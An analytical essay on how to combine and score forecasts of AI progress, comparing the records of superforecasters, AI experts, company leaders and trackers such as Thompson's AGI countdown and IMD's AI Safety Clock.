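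The real answers on full automation were similarly divided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a few people gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. When answers are split like this, a small change in who responds can move the median substantially.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast differs from the original ones in several ways at once, which makes the effect of the median hard to isolate. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations and used more flexible curves, though the curves made hardly any difference. These are the dates he gives for a 20% and an 80% chance:

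| Forecast | 20% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks), mean | 2031 | 2110 |
| Full automation (occupations), mean | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2103 |

The merged 20% date lies between the two original ones, so merging alone could explain it. The merged 80% date is earlier than both original ones, which merging can't explain. Taking the mean of the merged answers would give a date between 2110 and 2843, so the earlier date of 2103 must come from using the median. The choice between mean and median can therefore greatly change the estimate of how long AI might take, even with the same responses.

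Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines years or probabilities. The mean seems better for a reader who thinks either camp could be right, because it keeps some probability on both views. The median suits someone who wants to describe a typical researcher's view, so a careful report would give both.

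### Weights set by judgement

Most sources on AI timelines have no scores from which to calculate weights. Epoch AI's *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines* (2023) covered both formal models and judgement-based forecasts. Epoch's staff instead assigned explicit weights to the models and forecasters based on how convincing they found each one.

These weights reflect the staff's opinions, and a group with different views about AI would have chosen different ones. But because Epoch published them, a reader who distrusts a model can reduce its weight and see how much the result changes.

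Epoch's review also shows that the choice of rule for combining forecasts can make little difference. When David Atkinson was adding a group's new forecast to the review, he recombined its members' individual forecasts by fitting a gamma curve to each and averaging the log odds, and the result was close to that of the original method. The group was small, with fewer extreme answers to distort the result than a survey of thousands would have.

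Anyone assigning weights by judgement also has to check whether the sources depend on each other. Suppose a reader gives 30% of the weight to Cotra's report on training costs and 20% to Karnofsky's forecast, which drew on it. Close to half of the total could then rest on a single analysis. The reader could instead decide how much weight the two deserve together, then divide it between them. It then helps to repeat the calculation with a sceptic's weights and an enthusiast's, and to publish the range of results.

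## How accurate each group of experts has been

Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to compare several groups of experts. On benchmark scores, most groups expected less progress than there was, and superforecasters expected less than AI experts did. On jobs and economic growth, people who expected little change have been right so far. This evidence is limited because it covers only a few dozen questions, and many of the answers depended on how quickly large language models improved after 2022.

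### The 2022 tournament

The best test of superforecasters against domain experts is still the XPT, whose 169 participants made their forecasts in the months before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology as well as AI. Across all 38, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce.

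On the four AI outcomes that the institute reports separately, the experts did better. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
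| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes improbable, but the experts gave each one between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so multiplying the four ratios, which gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would count one surprise four times. Treating the results as a single observation of average strength gives a ratio of about 3 to 1. Using that ratio, a reader who had trusted both groups equally would give the experts roughly three quarters of the weight on questions like these.

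On the climate questions, experts again expected more of the technology than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. These results are a reason for caution about the AI specialists' record. Perhaps specialists in any technology tend to expect a lot of it, and the AI specialists were lucky to be in a field where higher expectations were more accurate.

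Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is only limited evidence of poor forecasting.

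Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining forecasts therefore helped much more than choosing the right group. But the median was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it was more accurate than assuming no change.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with their views about long-term risk, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores don't favor either people who worry about AI catastrophe or people who dismiss it. The test didn't cover when participants expected AGI, so it doesn't show whether accurate forecasters expect it sooner.

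One XPT question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (99 ÷ 91), because both groups expected that outcome. A sceptic who gives low probabilities can therefore lose a lot of credibility on one question and need many questions where the predicted event doesn't happen to regain it.

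### LEAP's early results

LEAP has asked about events in 2026 and 2030, and AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

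This was a four-year error in one sense, but it came from a small number of problems. A reader commenting below the institute's report says that the test set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems. With so few problems, luck alone could easily move a model's score by 10 points. The commenter adds that four earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 improved less on their combined result than on any single model's.

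Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined LEAP in August 2025, reports that AI had reached a higher score of 53% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On a set of 15 problems, 33% is five problems and 53% is eight. The site changes its problems over time, so the higher score most likely came from a different set or a different model, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. The panel's forecast was too low on either figure.

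Panelists also underestimated AI on FrontierMath. Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most forecasts, and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for software tasks show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Experts and superforecasters expected a time horizon of about 3.5 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

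Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this benchmark. Their median date for AI managing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. On most LEAP questions, superforecasters and experts give similar answers, and opinions vary more within each group than between the two. For LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030, for instance, the median expert said 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters said at least 60%. The institute wants to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other subjects, which would be more useful for setting weights than another comparison of group medians.

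### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts of the events of 2025 from a different kind of crowd. Epoch AI counts 421 entrants, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Many were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Of the groups whose forecasts have been scored, they were probably among the most bullish about AI progress.

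| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
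| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is much better than the XPT's result, but the entrants were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, and some of them answered after OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score of 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the median entrant before the announcement expected a score below 24% at the end of 2025. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts, so the final median of 40% was accurate largely because of when they answered.

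Entrants also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the entrants' accuracy.

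The entrants' clearest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this doesn't explain the error. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple within the year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but the actual total was over $30 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, the person Clarke's respondents had said they deferred to most often, came third. This is some evidence that their trust was reasonable, but it covers only one year and ten questions, and she could have placed that high by chance.

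Entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate overall. The later group did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks therefore didn't show whose HLMI date to trust, even though the two kinds of forecast were related.

### AI researchers' task milestones

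Published AI researchers have the longest record. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later and concluded that, taken together, they were "just right". By then AI was writing essays but couldn't yet fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

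This verdict is about whether predictions were too early or too late on average. A group that expects some tasks years too early and others years too late can be right on average and still be a poor guide to any particular task. The verdict does count against the idea that AI researchers are always too pessimistic or too optimistic about their own field.

Their later forecasts about mathematics look much worse. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. If OpenAI's claim about one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes equations, holds up, AI reached that milestone less than two years after the survey. A median of 2054 doesn't rule that out, but a researcher with that median who thought each year equally likely to bring success would have given it only about a 4% chance by then.

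In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) similarly asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

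### Grading *AI 2027*

Unlike most public forecasts, *AI 2027* is full of dated details that people can check. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate, from August 2026, that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. That was 16 months after publication, so the estimate would put events about two to five months behind. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so they had expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

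Other measures give different results. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario. According to Zvi, METR's researchers hadn't expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's upper figure is just inside METR's range, so the surprise is smaller than the doubling alone suggests.

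*AI 2027* would seem too cautious to a grader who relies on revenue, but far too aggressive to one who relies on the length of real workplace tasks that AI can handle. Naam says that this length grew dramatically more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. METR's estimate can't settle the dispute, because it comes from scores on well-specified tests, and the two sides disagree about whether such tests reflect real work.

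These grades also all concern the scenario's less controversial predictions. Many people expected better coding tools and higher revenue by 2026. The scenario's more distinctive claim was that AI would soon take over AI research and improve itself very rapidly. Kokotajlo now says this will happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 make that claim a little more believable, but they don't test it.

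### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd's October 2026 article is the only one of these comparisons that includes company leaders. Looking back over 18 months, he concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. His rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

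He also scores his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing industry hype. He now thinks about three of the article's informal forecasts were on track and three or four were too slow. Of his five formal forecasts on LEAP, three had outcomes within his stated ranges and the other two were much too low.

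Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. He often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by equal amounts in equal times. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved can soon start rising quickly.

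Todd has an interest in the result because it helps him answer critics of his article. He does report his misses, and most of the numbers are easy to check. 80,000 Hours also rates company leaders highly, but Todd co-founded it, so its rating is hardly independent confirmation.

His ranking of the leaders is harder to verify than the rest because it depends on which of their remarks he included. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and its results are much less flattering. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. Company heads made three of the four that failed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would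 write 90% of code.

A forecaster's score also depends on how much lateness the scorer allows. The ledger marks Amodei's coding forecast as a miss because the date passed. Todd's rule would have extended the deadline, originally six months from March 2025, to September 2026, and by then the forecast was at least nearly true of Anthropic's own code. Some remarks are too vague to score, such as the warning in *2025 in AI predictions* from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines.

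Even if Todd's rule is right about the past 18 months, it isn't clear how to apply it to AGI. In April 2025 the heads of three leading laboratories expected AGI within five years. If events happen up to a year later than they forecast, AGI would arrive in 2030 or 2031. If events take up to three times as long as they forecast, it would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Both readings fit "six to 18 months" equally well, and a record of short-range forecasts isn't enough to choose between them.

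### How one surprise can reverse a ranking

Suppose two people forecast what AI will have done by the end of a year. They answer six questions about whether AI will pass a certain score on a benchmark, and four about whether it will have caused some large change in employment or growth. The forecaster who expects fast progress gives each benchmark 80% and each economic change 40%. The one who expects slow progress gives them 30% and 10%. None of the economic changes happens, and the six benchmark results all depend on a single new model. AI passes all six if the company releases the model in December, but none if the release slips to January.

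| Brier score | Release in December | Release in January |
|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Slow forecaster | 0.30 | 0.06 |

If the release is delayed by a few weeks, the forecaster who had clearly scored better scores clearly worse, although neither person's judgement has changed. If the two release dates were equally likely, the slow forecaster was the better one, with an expected score of 0.18 against 0.27. An analyst who weighted the two by their results would still favour the worse forecaster half the time.

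The real record has the same weakness, because almost all of it comes from one period of rapid progress. Anyone who always says that a breakthrough is near looks more accurate than they are in such a period. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's earlier article, recalls that Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. A reader who applied Todd's rule to Musk's 2015 prediction would have expected it by 2018. The rule describes how one set of predictions turned out in 2025 and 2026, and it could stop working if progress slows.

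Scoring forecasts before their deadlines adds a further bias. If someone predicts that AI will reach a score of 40% by the end of 2026, a higher score at any point in the year shows that the forecast was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until December 31. Todd was writing in October, and several of the LEAP forecasts he discusses ran to the end of the year. Most of those that were too low had already been exceeded, while any that were too high still counted as open. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was still open, though he thinks it may prove too high.

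The XPT's Olympiad question has a milder version of this problem because it asked for a date. If AI had not won gold in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their doubts.

### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An older analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

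Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects on the world and overestimated others, so it would be too simple to say that experts underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. They have repeatedly underestimated how much money AI companies would make. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But the AI Digest entrants expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

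So the slow forecasts were right about AI's effect on total output and employment, but not about how quickly people would start using and paying for it. A company can buy a lot of AI before it needs fewer staff. A forecaster's record on revenue or benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on milestones such as automating an occupation, and the outcomes needed to test that accuracy have barely begun to occur. For example, LEAP's median expert expects people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new recruits at large technology companies until 2040.

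### Weights the record supports

For benchmark scores a year or two ahead, the record supports a pooled forecast that weights AI experts somewhat more heavily than superforecasters. The XPT's ratio of three to one looks like an upper limit, since LEAP's superforecasters have matched or exceeded the experts' forecasts on METR's benchmark. The pool should also include a simple continuation of the trend, which neither group beat in the XPT. Todd's experience suggests fitting the trend on a logarithmic scale and checking whether progress has recently sped up.

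For AGI, the choice between those two groups hardly matters, because their LEAP medians are only three years apart. Choosing between the panel and the AI Futures Project changes the date by decades, but the evidence on accuracy is much weaker for that choice. The project's best-known forecast has done well on some measures and badly on others, and its most favourable overall grade came from its own authors. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who gave early HLMI dates were no more accurate than the rest. These results are a reason to give the project's forecasts real weight alongside other experts' forecasts, but not to rely on them alone.

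Most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. The panelists have seen those results and may have already moved their AGI dates earlier, so a reader who also moves them could overcorrect. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same LEAP panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale with the rise of humans at the top. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap between them. Their AGI forecasts come from the second survey, so they probably already include part of any correction for past underestimates.

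## Progress indexes and trackers built on expert statements

Some websites collect and weigh experts' remarks, forecasts and research results, then publish a running figure, which may be a percentage, a date or the time on a clock. The figure is easy to quote, but it is useful only to readers who know what it measures and what makes it change.

### Thompson's countdown

Since 2020, Alan D. Thompson, who writes a newsletter about AI and advises companies on it, has published a single percentage for how close the world is to AGI in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026). Below the figure he keeps a long log of dated entries, most with links. Some entries raise the figure, some repeat it, and some are labelled "INFO" and don't change it. The figure reached 98% in July 2026 and 99% in September, and was still 99% when he updated the page on November 11.

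Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, and superintelligence as one that performs at the level of an expert in practically any field. His countdown uses what he calls a slightly stricter definition of AGI, which adds the ability to act in the physical world. One version of this definition requires a machine to understand the world as well as "any human, in practically every field". Taken literally, that includes experts, so the machine would already be close to a superintelligence by his other definition. In practice he judges by the average person, who, according to his checklist, speaks two languages and can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but can't build a house.

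One reader objected that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent after he lost the use of his body. Thompson answered that new situations can be physical, that Hawking had more than two decades of full movement in which to learn, and that the major intelligence tests for children involve handling blocks and other objects. These are fair reasons for including a body in a definition of general ability, though the point about Hawking's early life shows only that a body may help someone learn. Because the definition includes a body, the countdown could stay at 99% even if AI took over all office work tomorrow.

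Thompson sells talks, consulting and subscriptions, and he lists large asset managers, Fortune 500 companies and government agencies among his clients. A figure close to 100% makes such advice seem more urgent. However, he did not add the last percentage point when several well-known people were declaring that AGI had arrived, and readers can use his links to check most of what he reports.

### Experts' words as evidence

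In November 2020 the countdown rose from 20% to 30%. The entry mentions GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, but its only justification is a quotation from Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI: "I think GPT-3 is artificial general intelligence, AGI." If Thompson agreed, he should have set the figure at 100%. He may instead have taken the remark as a sign of a large advance, which is reasonable if Leahy wouldn't have said the same about a weaker model.

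The figure rose from 42% to 48% in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Alongside the increase, Thompson quotes Microsoft researchers who wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. He adds that they had deleted the paper's original title, "First Contact With an AGI System". Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its researchers were not impartial.

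In 2026 Thompson logged four stronger statements as information and didn't move the figure. In March Mark Gubrud said, "I invented the term, and I say we have achieved AGI." The next day Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he thought so too. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks agreed in May. In August the computer scientist Paul Graham said that anyone in 1980 would have called current models AGI.

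Thompson doesn't give a rule for this. He may have stopped counting praise for language models once the remaining gaps were mostly in robotics and the senses. That would explain the entries from 2026, but not one from October 2023, when he logged as information a claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, that AGI was "already here". The countdown was then at 55%, so it had plenty of room to rise.

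Each remark might instead raise the figure by a fixed share of the points remaining. Leahy's remark raised it by an eighth of them (10 out of 80), and the Microsoft researchers' by about a tenth (6 out of 58). In March 2026, a tenth of the 3 remaining points would have been only 0.3, too little to show in a whole number. But in October 2023, a tenth of the 45 remaining points would have been 4.5, and the figure didn't move then either.

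The rule that fits best is that the figure changes for new models but not for comments on existing ones. GPT-4 was new in March 2023, while GPT-3 was about six months old when Leahy's remark entered the log. If so, the quotations add nothing. Readers would have to decide whether GPT-4 itself was worth six points, but Thompson provides no scale for that, and he doesn't describe what GPT-3 could do.

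A declaration that AGI exists is hard to use in any tracker because it gives no future date or probability, and mostly shows which definition the speaker has in mind. Gubrud's claim to have invented the term gives him some authority on its original meaning, but not on what today's machines can do. Huang and Ghodsi run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. A list of such declarations will also grow regardless of AI progress, because people who think AGI hasn't arrived rarely announce it.

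### Dissenting experts

When AI systems won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Thompson quoted Terence Tao's doubts from the month before and said they showed how hard people find it to understand exponential growth. He is less critical of optimists. Next to his list of milestones, he still quotes DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Thompson marks truthfulness as unmet in 2025 on his own checklist, but he doesn't comment on Suleyman's incorrect prediction.

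His longest criticism is of *A Definition of AGI*, a paper from October 2025 in which Hendrycks and colleagues also scored AI models as a percentage of AGI. Their results were much lower than his:

| Model | Hendrycks and colleagues | Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 88% (his figure for o3, which he considers comparable) |

Thompson's best objection is that the paper measures something different from what he does. As he quotes it, a score of 100% requires the abilities of a "highly proficient" and well-educated person, while he requires only those of an average person. He also objects that the paper leaves out physical skills and relies on a theory of human intelligence he calls highly controversial. Leaving out physical skills should have raised the paper's scores, since machines were weakest there, so it can't explain why they are lower than his. The higher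 standard probably explains part of the gap, and Thompson's generous scoring may explain some of the rest.

Thompson also argues that including some of the paper's authors, particularly "a long-time AI critic from NYU", gives it an "intellectually dishonest bias". A critic's name on a paper doesn't show that its scores are wrong. He raised no similar concern when Microsoft's researchers praised a model their employer had helped fund. Judging experts by whether they agree with you is especially damaging in a tracker, because readers see only the resulting figure.

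### What "99% of the way" means

Thompson's countdown figure, "99% of the way" to AGI, has no date attached, so no outcome could show that it was wrong. A forecast that gave AGI a 99% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would prove a bad one if AGI hadn't arrived by then. In October 2026 Thompson wrote that the last 1% depended on a single demonstration of a robot doing fine assembly work in several steps, and that this looked imminent. If the demonstration takes until 2035, the countdown can stay at 99% for nine years without Thompson having to record an error.

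The figure doesn't measure the time left either. It rose by 24 points in 2024, by 8 in 2025 and by 3 in the first ten months or so of 2026. At the 2024 pace, it would have reached 100% in the middle of 2025. Several readers sent Thompson extrapolations of his figures in 2023, two of them made with GPT-4, and all four dates have passed:

| Extrapolation made in | Date it gave for 100% | Thompson's figure at that date |
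|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (GPT-4) | July 18, 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 (GPT-4) | January 26, 2025 | 88% |

The last extrapolation used the most data and gave the earliest date. Readers made these forecasts, not Thompson, but the forecasts show what happens when people treat the percentage as a measure of how far progress has come towards a goal.

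The projected date also depends on the choice of scale. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores rose by 31 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 42 points would take until late 2028. Thompson's figure rose by 40 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o3, which put the end of his scale in June 2025, a projection that has already proved wrong. The same method therefore gives dates more than three years apart for much the same run of models.

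Extrapolating from the countdown makes sense only if each point stands for the same amount of progress, and nothing ensures that. OpenAI's video generator Sora raised the countdown by four points in February 2024. In October 2026 Google reported a method that lets a language model keep learning without forgetting what it learned before. Thompson called this ability one of the last missing pieces, but the countdown stayed at 99%. A scale that stops at 100 leaves little room for later advances if earlier ones were scored generously.

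Thompson has a rough list of milestones for the upper half of the scale, but the countdown hasn't followed it. He placed truthfulness at around 50%, which the countdown reached in June 2023, yet he considered that milestone cleared only in October 2026, after a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon made up an answer to 15% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly. Thompson judged this at least as good as the average person, but the research he cited was about how often people lie, which is different from inventing facts in the belief that they are true.

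Thompson placed a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak at around 80% on his countdown. The test requires a machine to walk into a strange house and make coffee. The countdown passed 80% in September 2024 because of o1, a language model without a body. Two years later, Thompson wrote that robots from the company Figure had fulfilled the test "at scale" in 30 unfamiliar homes, and he raised the countdown to 99%. The robots' three tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, none of which involved coffee, and Figure reported a success rate of 56% under strict grading.

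It isn't clear what the last point is for. Thompson marks furniture assembly as achieved in 2026 on his checklist, but describes it as still open in his log for November. In another November entry, he lists sensing temperature and texture as unfinished, although the checklist has marked touch as achieved since 2025. No entry in the log lowers the figure. Machines don't usually lose abilities, so a measure of achievement has less reason to fall than a probability does. But a company's demonstration can turn out to be less impressive than it looked, and the credit for it should then be removed.

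### Other designs

Other trackers avoid some of these problems. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how prominent forecasters' predicted dates have changed. The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, expresses the risk from uncontrolled AGI as minutes to midnight. The AI Forecast Ledger and the State of AI Report count how many predictions came true.

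| Tracker | Whose views | Definitions and dates | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | His own, supported by remarks and results he selects | One milestone in several wordings; entries dated by month | No |
| FutureSearch | 15 forecasters and groups, including itself | One definition, loosely applied; forecast dates rounded to four points | No |
| IMD | Its own staff, using news, reports and expert opinion | Loosely defined midnight; readings dated | No |
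| AI Forecast Ledger | People who made the "loudest" predictions | A target date and a grading rule for each prediction | Yes, 5 of 11 settled by September 2026 |
| State of AI Report | Its own authors | Predictions for the next 12 months | Yes, 69 so far |

#### FutureSearch's chart

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, looked for people who had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges around them. This excluded most of the famous names in AI, who rarely make specific predictions and seldom update them. Following the same people over time is a real strength, because a change in the chart can't come from a change in who answered. (The exception is Metaculus, which appears as one of the 15.)

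The chart's author says that the people on it probably have the best track records, but gives no scores. The chart uses one milestone for all of them, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, which the author admits is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. Some of them also work closely together. For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with two others, so the chart contains fewer than 15 independent opinions.

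Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd did so, while several others moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch links these shifts to which AI companies were leading at the time, but the chart's dates are too coarse to test that. The chart can show a forecast from January 2026 as "late 2025", which hides whether the forecaster had seen the models released in between. The author also had a feeling about which way their own next update would go, which was a reason to update immediately, since revisions shouldn't be predictable.

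The chart ends in April 2026, so it doesn't include the AI Futures Project's large revision in November. A reader could easily mistake the chart for a current view.

#### Clocks

IMD set its clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2025) made the largest move a year later, from 24 minutes to 20. IMD (2026) then moved the clock to 18 minutes in March 2026. IMD's staff assess how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts and how much it can do in the physical world. They also consider regulation, and they draw on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Their dashboard is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much any expert's opinion affects the time.

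The clock is hard to interpret because it combines AI capability and regulation. A two-minute move could mean better AI, weaker laws or both. IMD's reasons for the March move included new AI agents and the American military's plans for AI. The same update described Europe starting to enforce its AI law, which should have pushed the clock the other way, and nobody outside IMD can tell how much each development counted.

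IMD says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares trying to do so to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. So the clock shouldn't count as a forecast. Extending its pace of 11 minutes in 18 months would put midnight in about August 2028, a date with no more meaning than the extrapolations of Thompson's figure.

Such clocks are modelled on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (2026) reports that critics have dismissed it as a stunt based on subjective judgements. It has at least moved in both directions. It started at seven minutes to midnight, went back to 17 in 1991 after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms treaty, and stood at 85 seconds in 2026. These moves roughly show what its keepers consider good and bad news, but the minutes can't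 be read as probabilities.

#### Averages of forecasts

Dashboards that average several forecasting platforms use better data, since the platforms ask defined questions and can eventually score the answers, but the averaging can undo this advantage. Suppose a dashboard combines Metaculus's median of 2033 for AGI with the LEAP experts' median of 2050. The average is the middle of 2041, but the two groups forecast different milestones, and LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the dashboard adds a third platform whose users mostly copy Metaculus, the average falls to 2038 without any new information. It would be safer to show the forecasts side by side, each with its question.

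*Frontier Watch*, a project announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, plans to ask invited experts how far away superintelligence is and to publish a combined estimate. It will never attribute individual scores, so experts can answer without worrying about how their employers or investors will react. This addresses one of the main biases in public remarks. But readers won't be able to check whether a particular expert was right, or whether the estimate moved because different people answered. Publishing each person's answers under a fixed code name would solve much of this.

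#### Counting hits and misses

The AI Forecast Ledger collects attention-grabbing predictions, so its record of one correct prediction out of five isn't an estimate of how often AI experts are right. Bold predictions also tend to have short deadlines. All five settled predictions had target dates of 2021 or 2025, while longer-range forecasts, such as Demis Hassabis's of AGI in five to ten years, remain open.

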